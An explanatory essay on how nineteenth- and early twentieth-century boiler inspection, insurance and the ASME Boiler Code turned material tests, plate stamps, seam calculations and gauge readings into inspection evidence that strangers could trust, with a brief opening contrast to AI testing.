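# How the ASME Boiler Code turned gauge and test readings into agreed inspection evidence, and what AI testing lacks

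## Steam boilers, how they failed, and who inspected them

A steam boiler is a closed metal vessel in which a fire turns water into steam under pressure. In the nineteenth century boilers drove mills, mines, ships and locomotives, and they burst often enough that owners, insurers and governments all wanted a way to tell a sound one from a dangerous one. Inspectors read gauges, tried valves, pumped the vessel full of water, crawled inside with a hammer and wrote down what they found. For decades, the people who relied on those findings were mainly the ones who had paid for them. By the 1920s an American state official could let a boiler run based on a stamp and a report from people he had never met. The people who now test artificial-intelligence (AI) models have no system as settled as this.

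### Why a boiler explodes rather than leaks

Water in an open pan boils at 212°F (100°C) and gets no hotter. In a closed vessel, the trapped steam raises the pressure, which raises the boiling point. Engineers state this pressure as gauge pressure, the pressure above atmospheric pressure, in pounds per square inch (psi). At a gauge pressure of 100 psi, water boils at about 338°F (170°C), so the boiler holds a large mass of liquid water far hotter than water in an open pan can get.

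If a plate tears, the pressure drops and the water is too hot to stay entirely liquid. Part of it flashes into steam, which cools the rest to 212°F. Standard steam tables give the amounts. A pound of water at 338°F holds about 129 British thermal units (Btu) more heat than a pound at 212°F, and turning a pound into steam takes about 970 Btu, so roughly an eighth of the water flashes. Steam at atmospheric pressure fills about 1,600 times the volume of the water it came from, so each cubic foot of water in the boiler releases about 200 cubic feet of steam.

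Marten, an engineer for an English boiler insurer, compared this to gunpowder, which burns slowly enough to keep pushing the shot until it leaves the gun. His comparison appears in *Records of Steam Boiler Explosions*, a book based on papers he read in 1866 and 1870. In the boiler-making handbook *Steam*, the engineering professor Robert Thurston estimates that a cubic foot of heated water at 60 to 70 psi holds about as much energy as a pound of gunpowder, and that a plain cylindrical boiler at 100 psi stores enough to throw itself more than three and a half miles into the air. In real explosions, much of that energy went into tearing apart the boiler and the building. Even so, some boilers travelled half a mile or more, as Fitch told an American insurance audience in 1916 in *Some Distinctive Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting*.

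Rising pressures made the problem worse. Bartrip's *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain* reports that eighteenth-century British boilers rarely worked above 10 psi, but that from the early 1800s engineers ran them at more than 30 psi. Recorded explosions in Britain rose from 2 in the first decade of the nineteenth century to 104 in the 1840s and 483 in the 1860s. Those in the 1860s killed 710 people. Some of the rise reflects better records and more boilers, and the early counts are almost certainly far too low.

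### How boilers gave way

Many people at the time thought boiler explosions were mysterious, and witnesses at inquests talked of electricity or of steam breaking up into explosive gases. This mattered for inspection because inspectors could not check for a cause nobody understood. The Manchester engineer William Fairbairn insisted on a simpler explanation, which Electric Scotland reproduces in a life of him. He said a boiler exploded when the steam pressure was more than it could withstand, either because the pressure had risen or because the boiler had weakened.

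Pressure in a boiler rose when steam could not escape. A safety valve is a weighted valve that lifts at a set pressure to let steam out. Attendants who wanted more power wedged it shut or put bricks on it. Marten listed 1,046 boiler explosions from the start of the nineteenth century to 1866. He could assign a cause to 649 of them and attributed 137 to over-pressure.

Water carries heat away from the plates over the fire. If the level drops below a plate, or a crust of scale keeps the water off it, the iron overheats, softens and gives way at a pressure it would normally withstand. Marten found that people blamed explosions on low water more often than on any other cause, usually saying that somebody had let cold water into a red-hot boiler. Experimenters had deliberately done this more than once without causing an explosion. The explanation suited owners because it let them blame the stoker.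 Of the 219 British explosions that Marten recorded over the next four years, he attributed only 28 to low water, scale, mud or flues set too high.

Worn, corroded or burnt plates accounted for 89 of the 219. Corrosion damaged the iron from inside where the feed water was bad and from outside where seams leaked behind brickwork, and it could go unseen for years. At Aberaman in Wales, two boilers exploded together in 1864 after eight years of pitting that those in charge had watched but not thought dangerous.

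Cracks were harder to find. A boiler plate flexes slightly whenever the pressure or temperature changes, and it flexes most where its thickness changes suddenly, as along a seam. The flexing can open a deep, narrow furrow there, which corrosion deepens because the protective scale keeps flaking off. *Steam* adds that the strain from uneven heating is generally greatest while the fire is getting going, before the boiler has any pressure, so a crack may start then and the plate may fail soon afterwards under quite moderate pressure.

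Marten concluded that periodic examination would have caught nearly all the faults in construction, wear and operation. His employer sold these examinations, so the claim warrants some caution. In his own breakdown, just 62 of the 219 explosions came from faults that only such an examination could detect, while 54 came from things a careful attendant should have prevented and 95 from bad construction or repair.

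### What each party wanted from an inspection

The builder wanted to sell boilers, often against competitors who had little training and charged less. He valued a good inspection as a testimonial to his workmanship. The owner wanted uninterrupted steam and wanted to avoid blame after an accident. The insurer needed to decide whether to insure a boiler and what to charge. The inspector reported to whichever of them employed him.

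The British state mostly became involved only after a fatal explosion, through the coroner's inquest. Juries without engineering knowledge returned verdicts of accidental death, and Fairbairn complained that owners took these as permission to carry on. In the 1860s the Home Office and the Board of Trade each argued that land boilers were the other's responsibility. The United States Congress had gone further with steamboats, creating a federal inspection service through the Steamboat Act of 1852. *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt, 2008) traces the early history of that service.

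The people who worked beside the boilers had no inspector of their own. When British trade unions took up the matter in the 1870s, they asked for an examination for boiler attendants rather than an inspector, because inspecting the plates would not stop an attendant from being careless.

### Manchester: inspection first, money later

Fairbairn had given evidence at a series of boiler inquests. In 1851 he told a Stockport inquest that an association, under local or national government, should keep registers of boilers. By 1853 he wanted boiler owners to run the association themselves. The Association for the Prevention of Steam Boiler Explosions, later the Manchester Steam Users' Association, formally began on 23 January 1855 with 271 of the 635 steam users its promoters had invited. Fairbairn said openly that he also wanted to leave the government no pretext for inspecting boilers.

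Members paid £2 to join and thirty shillings a year for each boiler. After every visit the inspector wrote a report, filed one copy and sent the other to the owner. The report was only advice, and the association lost no money if a boiler burst after the inspector had passed it.

The association lost customers over that last point. In 1859 a rival, the Steam Boiler Assurance Company, began selling inspection and insurance together. The Manchester committee objected that insurance would make owners careless, but competition led it to adopt a guarantee in 1864. Under the terms in force in the 1870s, the association paid for up to £300 of damage, other than by fire, if a boiler it had approved exploded. The life of Fairbairn calls this less an indemnity than a pledge that the association meant to inspect properly. The pledge had some substance, since the association had 2,689 boilers under inspection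 in 1874 and an income of £5,236. Eighteen claims at the full amount would have exceeded that year's income.

The association covered only a small share of the country's estimated 100,000 to 200,000 boilers. Grace's Guide's *Manchester Steam Users Association* reports that only one of the 44 explosions it counted in the year to mid-1896 happened to a member's boiler. That is consistent with inspection working very well, but it can't show how well, because most boilers belonged to non-members and the owners who joined were probably more careful to begin with.

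### Hartford: a policy with an inspector attached

In 1857, a group of young businessmen in Hartford, Connecticut, began meeting as the Polytechnic Club to discuss science in everyday life, and they often talked about boiler explosions. On 30 June 1866 they founded the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company (Hartford Steam Boiler), which they had decided would combine inspection and insurance from the start. According to the company, which now calls itself HSB, they reasoned that the policy would be an incentive to inspect and a guarantee that the inspection was good.

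Its early premiums ran from 1 to 1½ per cent of the sum insured, depending on the pressure, with a minimum of $30 a year. In Fitch's example, a plant insured two boilers for $750 each and its machinery and buildings for another $2,500. At 80 psi, the owner paid $40 a year for this $4,000 of cover.

Scientific American's *Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance* printed Hartford Steam Boiler's report for February 1869. That month the company's inspectors made 180 visits and examined 332 boilers, 84 of them from the inside. They found 226 defects, called 26 of them dangerous, and condemned four boilers. The company said it insured a boiler only after the owner had put it in good repair. Being able to withhold a policy gave it leverage over owners that an adviser, who could only recommend repairs, did not have.

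### Where the insurer's incentive is weak

An insurer that pays for explosions would seem bound to inspect. The arithmetic is less obliging. Let *p* be the yearly chance that a boiler explodes without inspection, *q* the chance with it, *L* the sum the insurer would have to pay and *c* the yearly cost of inspecting. Inspection pays for itself in saved claims only if

(*p* − *q*) × *L* > *c*.

British figures from the 1860s give a rough estimate of what inspection could save an insurer. About 48 explosions were recorded a year among 100,000 boilers, or one for every 2,000. Owners often took out a policy for a nominal sum, perhaps £100, because cheap inspection came with it. Even if inspection had prevented every explosion, it would have saved the insurer about one shilling a year on such a policy, while the Manchester association charged thirty shillings to inspect. Counting unrecorded explosions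 would raise the saving, though hardly thirtyfold. This is consistent with Bartrip's report that insurers with little at stake sometimes did not think the visit worthwhile.

Hartford Steam Boiler inspected anyway, probably because inspection was what its customers were buying. Fitch pointed out that a manufacturer gains more from preventing an explosion than from being compensated for one, and by 1916 inspection took about half of all premium income in the business. He also warned that insurers who saved on inspection risked a disproportionate rise in losses, but he gave no figures. The sums insured had also grown by then. One policy might cover the neighbours' property and the owner's liability for deaths and injuries, up to several hundred thousand dollars. At the same rate of one in 2,000, a $200,000 policy puts $100 a year at stake, while Fitch's premium formula allowed $25 per boiler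 for inspection and overheads together, so saved claims alone can justify inspection on a policy of that size.

Insurers had a financial incentive to prevent only the losses they covered. For much of the nineteenth century, British opinion held that insuring against harm to the public was contrary to public policy, so insurers did not pay for deaths among bystanders. In America, the usual cover was about $5,000 per boiler until a few years before 1916, whereas the 1905 boiler explosion at the Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people and caused about $250,000 in property losses. Insurers also had no reason to inspect boilers they did not insure. American railroads mostly left their locomotive boilers uninsured, and these had an exceptionally bad record. Fitch saw signs of improvement only after the Interstate Commerce Commission, a federal agency, required its approval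 of their design, construction and inspection.

### From a private report to a public stamp

In 1866, Hartford Steam Boiler's inspection findings mattered to the company and its customers. State officials had no common body for accepting one another's findings until half a century later. Most of the dates below come from Brennan's *One Code, One Inspector, One Stamp, One Hundred Years*.

| Year | Event |
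|---|---|
| 1866 | Hartford Steam Boiler begins business |
| 1880 | Engineers found the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) |
| 1888 | Hartford Steam Boiler draws up its own standards for boilers |
| 1889 | The American Boiler Manufacturers Association adopts them |
| 1905 | The Grover factory boiler explodes |
| 1911 | ASME sets up its Boiler Code Committee |
| 1915 | ASME publishes its boiler rules, the 1914 Code |
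| 1919 | State inspection officials form the National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors |

How useful a reading is to people who were not at the inspection depends on whether a second inspector would get the same result, whether the result is relevant to the danger, and whether those people will act on it.

The inspections of the 1860s met these criteria unevenly. State and city laws in America required only the hydrostatic test, in which the inspector fills the boiler with water and raises the pressure above the working pressure. Two inspectors would probably agree on whether a boiler had held, but Marten knew of old boilers that withstood double their working pressure while dangerously corroded. In February 1869 a Hartford inspector went inside a boiler, tapped the plates with a hammer and knocked a hole through one. The hole was direct evidence of danger, but finding it depended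 on where he struck, and another inspector might have struck somewhere else.

Hartford Steam Boiler acted on its own inspectors' word, but nobody else who had missed an inspection had to accept it. In Britain, the civil engineer Robert Rawlinson had proposed a remedy in 1866, after a boiler explosion brought down a textile mill. Owners would have a private body inspect their boilers and would keep a copy of the certificate for the government's factory inspector to examine. The Home Secretary favoured a bill, but none was introduced until 1869, when three members of Parliament brought in their own, for inspection under the Board of Trade. The private inspection companies lobbied against it, and its sponsors withdrew it that August without a debate.

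## Breaking tests and the calculation of a safe pressure

To set a limit on a boiler's pressure, an engineer needs to know roughly what pressure would burst it. But in 1830 many Americans did not believe that ordinary steam pressure burst boilers. Some blamed hydrogen, and witnesses reported a blue flame just before an explosion. Others blamed lightning, or cold water pumped onto overheated metal. Investigators had to address these theories before they could base a limit on bursting pressure.

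### Experiments on why boilers burst

The Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society founded in 1824 to promote the mechanic arts, appointed a committee on boiler explosions in 1830. The committee had no money for experiments and planned to send out questionnaires instead. Then Samuel Ingham, the Secretary of the Treasury, read about its work in a newspaper and offered to pay for experiments. The physicist Alexander Dallas Bache drew up a list of them and estimated the cost at about $1,500. According to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*, the federal government had never funded private research before. Bernhardt describes the plan as largely negative, in that the committee hoped to show what did not cause explosions as well as what did.

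Bache's group built two small boilers. One was a cylinder 14 inches long and 8 inches across, with brass ends and glass walls that let the experimenters watch the water boil. The other was iron, three feet long and a foot across, and sat in a brick furnace. Both had thermometers for the steam and the water and a gauge for the water level.

The group used them to test the cold-water theory. One respected steam engineer held that an overheated boiler would turn any water added to it straight into steam, with explosive force. When the experimenters added water, the steam pressure fell, and adding more water made it fall further. Cool water takes heat from the steam around it, and some of that steam condenses.

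The result did not rule out every version of the theory. When passengers on a steamboat crowded to one rail, the hull tilted and water drained out of the boilers on the high side, so their flues (the tubes that carried hot gas through the water) were left bare and overheated. When the boat righted, the water ran back over the hot iron. The chemist Walter Johnson plunged red-hot pieces of iron into water, measured the steam they made, and found that nine pounds of iron made about one pound of steam. Bernhardt reports that Johnson used this result to calculate that the returning water could produce a pressure of 906 psi in a typical boiler.

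Johnson's figure and Bache's falling pressure can both be right, because the outcome depends on how much hot metal the water touches and how much water there is to cool it. But Johnson had calculated his 906 psi from samples of iron in a bath of water. Nobody had read it on a gauge, and the deliberate trials that Marten knew of had produced no explosion. The committee had better evidence for a less dramatic danger of low water. It overheated copper and iron boilers and found that repeated heating and cooling weakened any metal the water did not cover.

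Steamboat men on the western rivers believed that only a sudden jump in pressure could make a boiler explode. According to Invention & Technology, the committee answered them by letting the pressure in a boiler rise gradually until it burst in an abandoned quarry outside Philadelphia. The explosion was as deadly as any caused by a sudden rise. Bernhardt says that the committee set up full-sized boilers in the quarry to test safety devices, so the site may have served both purposes. One such explosion was enough to refute the steamboat men, but it did not show how often boilers in service burst under slowly rising pressure.

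The committee also concluded that boiler plates could not split water into hydrogen and oxygen. Even if hot iron did split water, the iron would take up some of the oxygen, and the remaining gas would no longer be an explosive mixture. British engineers were still arguing over hydrogen as an explanation for boiler explosions in 1838, when *On the Explosion of One of the Boilers* (Timperley, Cubitt and colleagues) discussed a steam packet's boiler that had burst at Hull, in England.

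In its experiments, the committee found a flaw in a safety device that French law required on steamboat boilers. The device was a piece of alloy that would melt at a set temperature and either sound an alarm or open a hole for the steam. Steam pressure could squeeze some of the ingredients out of the alloy, which changed its composition and made it a poorer safeguard. Bache's remedy was to put the alloy inside a metal tube, which shielded it from the pressure while still letting heat reach it.

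Meanwhile, Johnson led a second group that studied the strength of boiler materials. He had no American work to build on, so he designed his own machine for pulling metal apart and used it on iron, steel and copper at high temperatures. The Franklin Institute issued its report on explosions in 1836 and its report on materials in 1837.

The old theories persisted after both reports. In March 1872, *Fallacious Theories of Boiler Explosions*, in The Manufacturer and Builder, was still arguing against "explosive electricity". Seven years later, *The Mysterious in Boiler Explosions*, in the *Engineer*, discussed a theory of the French scientist Boutigny. A drop of water on very hot metal floats on a film of its own steam and boils away slowly, but if the metal cools, the drop touches it and boils at once. Boutigny theorized that a large body of water might do the same in a boiler. The article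 accepted that this might explain some puzzling cases, but attributed most explosions to weak boilers.

It is not obvious why a boiler that merely gives way at its weakest place should fly to pieces. In *Note on Boiler-Explosions* (1893), Mason described heating water in a small tube with capped ends until the tube shattered. He reasoned that the slowly rising pressure first blew off one cap, and that the remaining water, now far above its boiling point at atmospheric pressure, flashed into steam and broke the tube apart. His evidence was the pattern of fragments from a very small vessel, so it proves little about any particular boiler. But his explanation attributes the violence of an explosion to the flashing water and its beginning to load and strength, and engineers could measure strength by breaking metal.

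### Breaking a piece of every plate

Testing a finished boiler to its breaking point would destroy it, so the steel mill cuts pieces from each plate before the boilermaker gets it, and breaks those. ASME's *Report of Boiler Code Committee*, the text of the 1914 Code, contains a specification for these tests that the steelmakers' own association had approved. It covers two grades of steel, flange and firebox. Firebox steel, the better grade, has tighter limits on phosphorus, which makes steel brittle when cold, and on sulphur, which makes it brittle when hot.

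The mill had to make one tension test, one cold-bend test and one quench-bend test from every plate as it came off the rolls. In a tension test, a machine grips a strip of steel by its ends and pulls, while the operator slides a weight along a beam to balance the pull. At a certain load the steel starts to stretch without resisting any harder, and the beam drops. That load marks the yield point, beyond which the strip will not spring back to its old length. The machine keeps pulling until the strip breaks. The strip's tensile strength is the highest load it carried divided by its original cross-sectional area. If a strip 1½ inches wide and ⅜ inch thick carries at most 33,750 pounds, its tensile strength is 60,000 psi.

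ASME required firebox steel to have a tensile strength between 55,000 and 63,000 psi, and a yield point of at least half the tensile strength. It may seem odd to reject steel for being too strong. But stronger steel is usually harder and stretches less before it breaks, and a boiler plate has to bend into a cylinder and then flex with every change of temperature. For the same reason the strip had to stretch by a minimum amount. The mill marked off 8 inches on it before the test and measured the distance again after the break, and the increase had to be at least

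1,500,000 ÷ tensile strength

per cent. For a strip that broke at 60,000 psi this comes to 25 per cent, so the 8 inches had to become 10. Thicker plate could stretch somewhat less, though never less than 20 per cent.

The bend tests checked for brittleness more directly. In the cold-bend test, the mill folded a strip of plate up to an inch thick flat on itself, and the outside of the fold was required not to crack. In the quench-bend test, before bending the strip, the mill heated it to a light cherry red, at least 1,200°F, and immediately plunged it into water at 80 to 90°F. Steel with too much carbon hardens under this treatment and cracks when bent. A boiler plate can be quenched in a similar way if it overheats and the water then returns.

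Firebox steel had to pass one more test, for hidden flaws. The tester took a piece of the broken tension strip, cut three shallow grooves across it on alternate sides, and snapped it at each groove with light hammer blows. He checked the broken faces, with a pocket lens if needed, for seams where the metal had not welded together and for cavities left by gas bubbles. No flaw could be longer than a quarter inch.

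Strict test limits can still let bad steel through if the mill may try again whenever a strip fails. ASME allowed a second tension test for insufficient stretch only if part of the break fell outside the middle third of the marked length. This exception was reasonable because a steel strip stretches most just beside the break, and if it breaks near one of the marks, some of that stretch lies outside them and the measurement comes out too low. A looser rule let the mill discard and replace a specimen that was badly machined or that "develops flaws". Bad machining has nothing to do with the quality of the plate, but a flaw in the strip may well be a flaw in the plate, and the specification gave no way to tell whether it was.

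### What the buyer could check

The mill had an interest in passing its own steel, so it mattered what the buyer's inspector was allowed to do. While the mill worked on the buyer's order, ASME required it to give the inspector free entry to every part of the works involved and reasonable facilities at no charge. The mill also had to test the plate before shipping it, unless the parties agreed otherwise, so the inspector could stand at the testing machine and watch the beam drop.

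The buyer did not have to rely on watching to check the steel's chemistry. The mill analysed a small test ingot taken while pouring each melt of steel, and gave the buyer a copy of the result. The buyer could then make a check analysis from the broken tension strip of any plate. This gave a second measurement, made by someone with the opposite interest and on the finished plate rather than the ingot. The buyer had five working days from receiving the samples to report a rejection. He also had to keep the samples for two weeks from the date of the test report, and the mill could ask for a rehearing within that time, so both sides would be arguing about the same piece of steel.

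The buyer could still reject a plate that had passed the tests if it later showed injurious defects. This mattered because the three test strips are a small part of a plate that may be many feet long, and a flaw in the middle of the plate might not extend to where the mill cut them.

### The number on the plate

The inspector who later examined the boiler in a mill or a laundry had not seen the steel tested, but he had the stamp on the plate. ASME required the manufacturer to mark each shell plate in three places with the manufacturer's name, the grade of steel, the melt or slab number and the minimum tensile strength for that grade. Two of the marks went near opposite corners, and the third went near the centre, or wherever the buyer chose, so that it could be read on the completed boiler. The test specimens carried the same melt or slab number, so a person with the steel mill's records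 could trace the plate back to its tests.

The stamp showed the bottom of the permitted strength range, not the measured result. A plate that broke at 56,000 psi and another that broke at 62,000 would both be stamped 55,000. Stamping the minimum allowed for the fact that the test strip came from one part of the plate and another part could be weaker. ASME's rules also required the pressure calculation to use the stamped figure, so a better reading did not raise the pressure the boiler could carry, which removed any temptation to pick the best of several readings. The drawback was that the stamp discarded information, and a boilermaker who had paid for good steel might have preferred the higher number. A buyer could order softer steel with a lower range, but its stamp then had to show the lower minimum.

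A stranger could therefore learn from a stamp of 55,000 psi that strips from the plate had broken at 55,000 psi or more when a machine pulled them slowly, once, at ordinary temperature. The stamp did not cover the boilermaker's later work of rolling the plate into a curve and making rivet holes in it, and either operation could damage good steel. A single steady pull also does not reproduce years of flexing along a seam.

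### From plate strength to bursting pressure

The next step is to work out how hard the steam pulls on the plate. Take a cylindrical shell with inside radius *R* inches and plate *t* inches thick, under a gauge pressure of *P* psi, and imagine a flat cut that divides it lengthwise into two half-cylinders. Consider one inch of its length. The steam pushes the halves apart with a force equal to the pressure times the area of the opening between them, which is 2*R* square inches. The force is 2*PR* pounds. Two edges of plate hold the halves together, each with a cross-section of *t* square inches. The stress in the plate is therefore

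2*PR* ÷ 2*t* = *PR* ÷ *t*.

The steam also pushes on the ends of the cylinder, which stretches the plate lengthwise. This force is *P* times the area of the end, π*R*², and a complete ring of plate with a cross-section of about 2π*Rt* resists it. The resulting stress is *PR* ÷ 2*t*, half the stress across the lengthwise seam. A plain cylinder is therefore much more likely to split along its length than around its circumference, so the lengthwise seam limits the pressure.

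If the shell had no seam, it would burst when *PR* ÷ *t* reached the tensile strength of the steel. A riveted seam is weaker than the plate it joins, so the engineer multiplies the strength of the plate by the joint efficiency, the fraction of it that the seam keeps. He then divides by a factor of safety to get from a bursting pressure to a working one. The Code's rule for the maximum allowable working pressure is

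*P* = (*TS* × *t* × *E*) ÷ (*R* × *FS*),

where *TS* is the tensile strength stamped on the plate, *E* is the joint efficiency and *FS* is the factor of safety, which is 5 for a new boiler.

Anyone with a ruler can find *t* and *R*, and *TS* is on the stamp. *E* takes more work.

### How strong a riveted seam is

The Code works through the calculation for a double-riveted butt joint. In a butt joint the edges of the plate meet without overlapping (ASME did not allow overlapping lengthwise seams in large shells). The boilermaker covers the seam with two straps, a wide one inside the shell and a narrower one outside, and drives two rows of rivets on each side of the seam.

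The rivets in the inner row, nearer the seam, go through the plate and both straps, so each must shear in two places for the plate to pull free. The rivets in the outer row go through only the plate and the wide strap, so each needs to shear in only one place. The pattern repeats every 4⅞ inches along the seam, with one outer rivet and two inner ones in each repeat.

The engineer takes one repeat and lists every way it could fail. The plate can tear along a line of rivet holes, the rivets can shear, or the steel around a hole can crush where the rivet bears on it. Some of these must happen together before the seam comes apart. If the plate tears along the inner row, for example, the outer rivet still holds it to the strap until that rivet shears or crushes the strap.

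ASME fixed the strengths to use in the calculation. It set the strength of steel rivets at 44,000 pounds per square inch of cross-section in single shear and 88,000 in double shear, and the crushing strength of plate at 95,000. These were standard values, not measurements from the individual boiler. The mill tested rivet steel less closely than plate, with two tension tests and two of each bend test for a whole melt.

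In the example the plate is ⅜ inch thick, the straps are 5/16 inch and the rivets are ⅞ inch across after driving. A solid strip of plate 4⅞ inches wide would carry

4.875 × 0.375 × 55,000 = about 100,500 pounds.

The outer rivet hole removes ⅞ inch of that width and leaves 4 inches, which would carry

4 × 0.375 × 55,000 = 82,500 pounds.

The same kind of arithmetic gives the load for each of the other failures.

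| How the seam fails | Load needed (pounds) | Share of solid plate |
|---|---|---|
| Plate tears along the outer row | 82,500 | 82% |
| Plate crushes at the inner rivets and strap crushes at the outer one | 88,300 | 88% |
| Plate crushes at the inner rivets and the outer rivet shears | 88,800 | 88% |
| Plate tears along the inner row and strap crushes at the outer rivet | 90,400 | 90% |
| Plate tears along the inner row and the outer rivet shears | 90,900 | 90% |
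| All three rivets shear | 132,300 | 132% |

The seam fails in whichever way needs the least load, so its efficiency is that of the first row, 0.820. The rivets' large reserve of strength does not raise the efficiency.

Changing the spacing shows why the engineer has to work out every case. If the pattern repeated every 3 inches, the holes would take up a larger share of the plate, and the efficiency would drop to about 0.71. If it repeated every 6 inches, the plate along the outer row would keep 85 per cent of its strength, but each rivet would have to carry the load from a wider strip. The seam would then fail first by crushing, and its efficiency would again be about 0.71. An inspector who checked only whether the plate would tear would have passed this seam at too high a pressure.

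### The example boiler

Suppose a boiler has a shell 60 inches in inside diameter, of ⅜-inch plate stamped 55,000 psi, with the butt joint just described. Its radius is 30 inches. Without a seam it would burst, by calculation, at

55,000 × 0.375 ÷ 30 = 687.5 psi.

The seam lowers this to about 564 psi, and dividing by 5 gives 112.75 psi. Rounding down to stay within the limit gives a maximum allowable working pressure of about 112 psi. The same plate and seam in a 72-inch shell would be allowed only about 94 psi, because the stress increases with the radius.

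Two engineers working separately would get the same answer for this boiler from the stamp, the dimensions and the rivet layout. If they did not, they could go through the arithmetic together and find where they differed. In this respect the calculation was much better evidence than the sound of a hammer on a plate, which the man holding the hammer judged by ear. It was also better than a builder's assurance that his boilers were good for 150 psi. But the calculation alone could not reveal a thinned plate or a cracked seam, so the boiler could be unsafe even if the engineers agreed.

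### What the factor of 5 covers

The factor of safety is the breaking strength divided by the stress allowed in service. At 112.75 psi, the plate between the outer rivet holes of the example boiler carries about 11,000 psi, a fifth of the stamped tensile strength of 55,000 psi. The pressure could not safely rise almost fivefold, because the steel's yield point only had to be half its tensile strength, or 27,500 psi here. At two and a half times the working pressure, about 280 psi, the plate at the seam could begin to stretch permanently, and the seam might leak or distort long before it broke.

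Part of the factor of safety covers ordinary differences between the actual boiler and the calculation. ASME let a mill deliver plate up to 0.01 inch thinner than the buyer had ordered, which is nearly 3 per cent of a ⅜-inch plate. The calculation is also based on even stress across the plate and an equal load on each rivet. In a real seam, rivets that fill their holes better take more of the load, and the steel at the edge of a hole is under more stress than the steel midway between two holes.

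Another part of the factor allows for wear. If corrosion took 1/16 inch off the whole shell, the example boiler's factor at its original pressure would fall from 5 to about 4.2. The stamp would not change, and the owner could keep running the boiler at 112 psi unless somebody measured the plate and redid the calculation. A local furrow is worse than uniform wear because it can go most of the way through a plate while the rest of the shell is sound.

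Overheating can eliminate the whole factor of safety at once, because steel at a bright red heat keeps only a small part of the strength it has when cold. No practical thickness of plate guards against this, so the attendant has to keep the water level high enough to prevent overheating.

How much to allow for all this was a matter of judgment. The chance of failure depends on how far real boilers fall short of their calculated strength and how often their pressure rises above the limit. Both can differ greatly between groups of boilers with the same factor, so a factor of 5 does not correspond to any particular failure rate. Carefully kept boilers might run for decades at a factor of 3, while several in a group with bad feed water and neglected seams might fail at a factor of 5.

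To turn the factor into a probability of explosion, an engineer would have needed separate explosion counts for boilers built with factors of 4, 5 and 6, for example, but alike in age, water and care. The British counts combined boilers that differed in all these respects. The Code applied the factor of 5 to every new shell, whether its owner fed it clean or foul water. That made the rule easy to apply and check, and left differences between boilers to the inspectors who examined them in service.

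## The pressure gauge and the water glass

The example boiler may run at up to about 112 psi, but this limit only protects people if the attendant can tell when the boiler has reached it. He reads the pressure from a gauge and the water level from a glass tube. The inspector uses the same instruments, so he has to know how their readings can be wrong. In January 1890, the table of defects in Hartford Steam Boiler's magazine, The Locomotive, had separate lines for faulty pressure gauges and for boilers with no pressure gauge.

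### How a gauge turns pressure into movement

The French engineer Eugène Bourdon invented the usual boiler gauge in the mid-nineteenth century. It contains a thin-walled metal tube, flattened and bent into a C. One end is fixed and opens to the boiler, and the other is sealed and free to move. When the pressure rises, the tube straightens a little. *Bourdon Gauge* compares this to a paper party whistle that unrolls when somebody blows into it.

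The tube straightens because it is flat. Pressure inside pushes the flat sides apart and makes the tube rounder. If *h* is the distance between the inner and outer walls of the curve, and θ is the angle through which the tube bends, the outer wall is longer than the inner one by *h*θ. The metal hardly stretches, so this difference stays almost the same, and θ must shrink as *h* grows. When the pressure increases *h* by 1 per cent, a tube bent through 270° straightens by about 2.7°. Levers magnify the movement of the free end and turn the needle.

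Air presses on the outside of the tube, so the needle shows gauge pressure. The gauge measures how far the tube has bent. Its reading is right only if the metal is as springy as it was when the maker marked the dial and the boiler's pressure is reaching the tube.

### Four faults and the rules against them

The California Industrial Accident Commission's *Tentative Boiler Safety Orders* (1916) reprints the 1914 Code with the state's own changes. Its gauge rules are short, and most guard against a particular fault.

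Heat can make a gauge read wrong. Steam at 100 psi is at about 338°F, while the gauge maker Ashcroft, in *Why Do I Need a Steam Siphon and How Does It Work?*, gives the usual temperature limit of a gauge as 200°F. Heat makes the tube inside the gauge less stiff, so it bends too far, and enough heat damages it permanently. The Code therefore required a siphon, a looped pipe that holds water, or an equivalent device. The water transmits the pressure but keeps the steam out of the gauge. Ashcroft recommends filling the loop before installation, because otherwise the first steam could reach the tube directly. The weight of the water in a long vertical pipe adds a small error. A gauge ten feet below the top of the water reads about 4 psi high.

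Too much pressure can also strain the tube past its yield point. The tube then stays partly straightened, and the gauge reads too high from then on. saVRee's *Gauge Siphons* recommends a gauge whose normal working range does not strain the tube. The Code required the dial to read to at least one and a half times the maximum allowable working pressure, or 168 psi for a boiler limited to 112 psi. The extra range also lets the attendant see how far the pressure is over the limit. If the dial ended at 112 psi, the needle would rest against its stop whether the boiler was at 115 psi or 150 psi.

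A blocked pipe is more dangerous, because the needle may hardly move while the pressure climbs. Flakes of rust from an iron pipe can collect in a narrow passage. The Code required connections of brass, copper or bronze, which do not rust, although dirt and scale can still block them. Today's federal rules for steam locomotives, in the Code of Federal Regulations, require the railroad to clean the pipe each time it tests the gauge.

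The last fault is a closed cock. A gauge needs a cock so that someone can remove the gauge while the boiler is under steam, but if they forget to reopen the cock, the gauge is useless. The Code allowed one cock, near the gauge, with a handle that lay parallel to the pipe when the cock was open, so that anyone walking past could see whether the gauge was connected.

The Code let the builder attach the gauge to the water column, an upright fitting beside the boiler that carries the water glass. A closed valve between the column and the boiler would then cut off the gauge even if the gauge's own cock was open, so the Code required those valves to be locked or sealed open. California also required a boiler with such valves to have at least one gauge connected directly to the steam space, with a single cock between the two. New York Codes, Rules and Regulations still allow a second valve near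 the boiler where the pipe is longer than ten feet, if that valve can also be locked or sealed open.

### From the boiler gauge to a set of weights

A gauge can have the right pipe, siphon and dial and still give a wrong reading. So the Code also required a small connection with a valve, where an inspector could attach a test gauge while the boiler was in service, open the valve and compare the two readings.

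The test gauge has its own connection, so this comparison checks the boiler gauge together with its siphon, cock and pipe. A workshop test checks only the gauge, but it can cover many pressures, while an inspector beside a working boiler can compare the two gauges only at the boiler's current pressure. California required owners to remove the gauge for testing when they prepared the boiler for its annual internal inspection, and it also required the test-gauge connection on both older and new boilers.

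But a test gauge is another bent tube, and it can drift too. To check it, an operator uses a dead-weight tester. This has an upright piston of known area that fits closely in a cylinder of oil, and the gauge connects to the same oil. The operator puts weights on the piston until they balance the pressure beneath it, and spins the piston so that friction does not hold it up. The pressure is then the weight of the piston and its load divided by the piston's area. If the area is ⅛ square inch and the total weight is 14 pounds, the oil is at 112 psi and the gauge should read 112.

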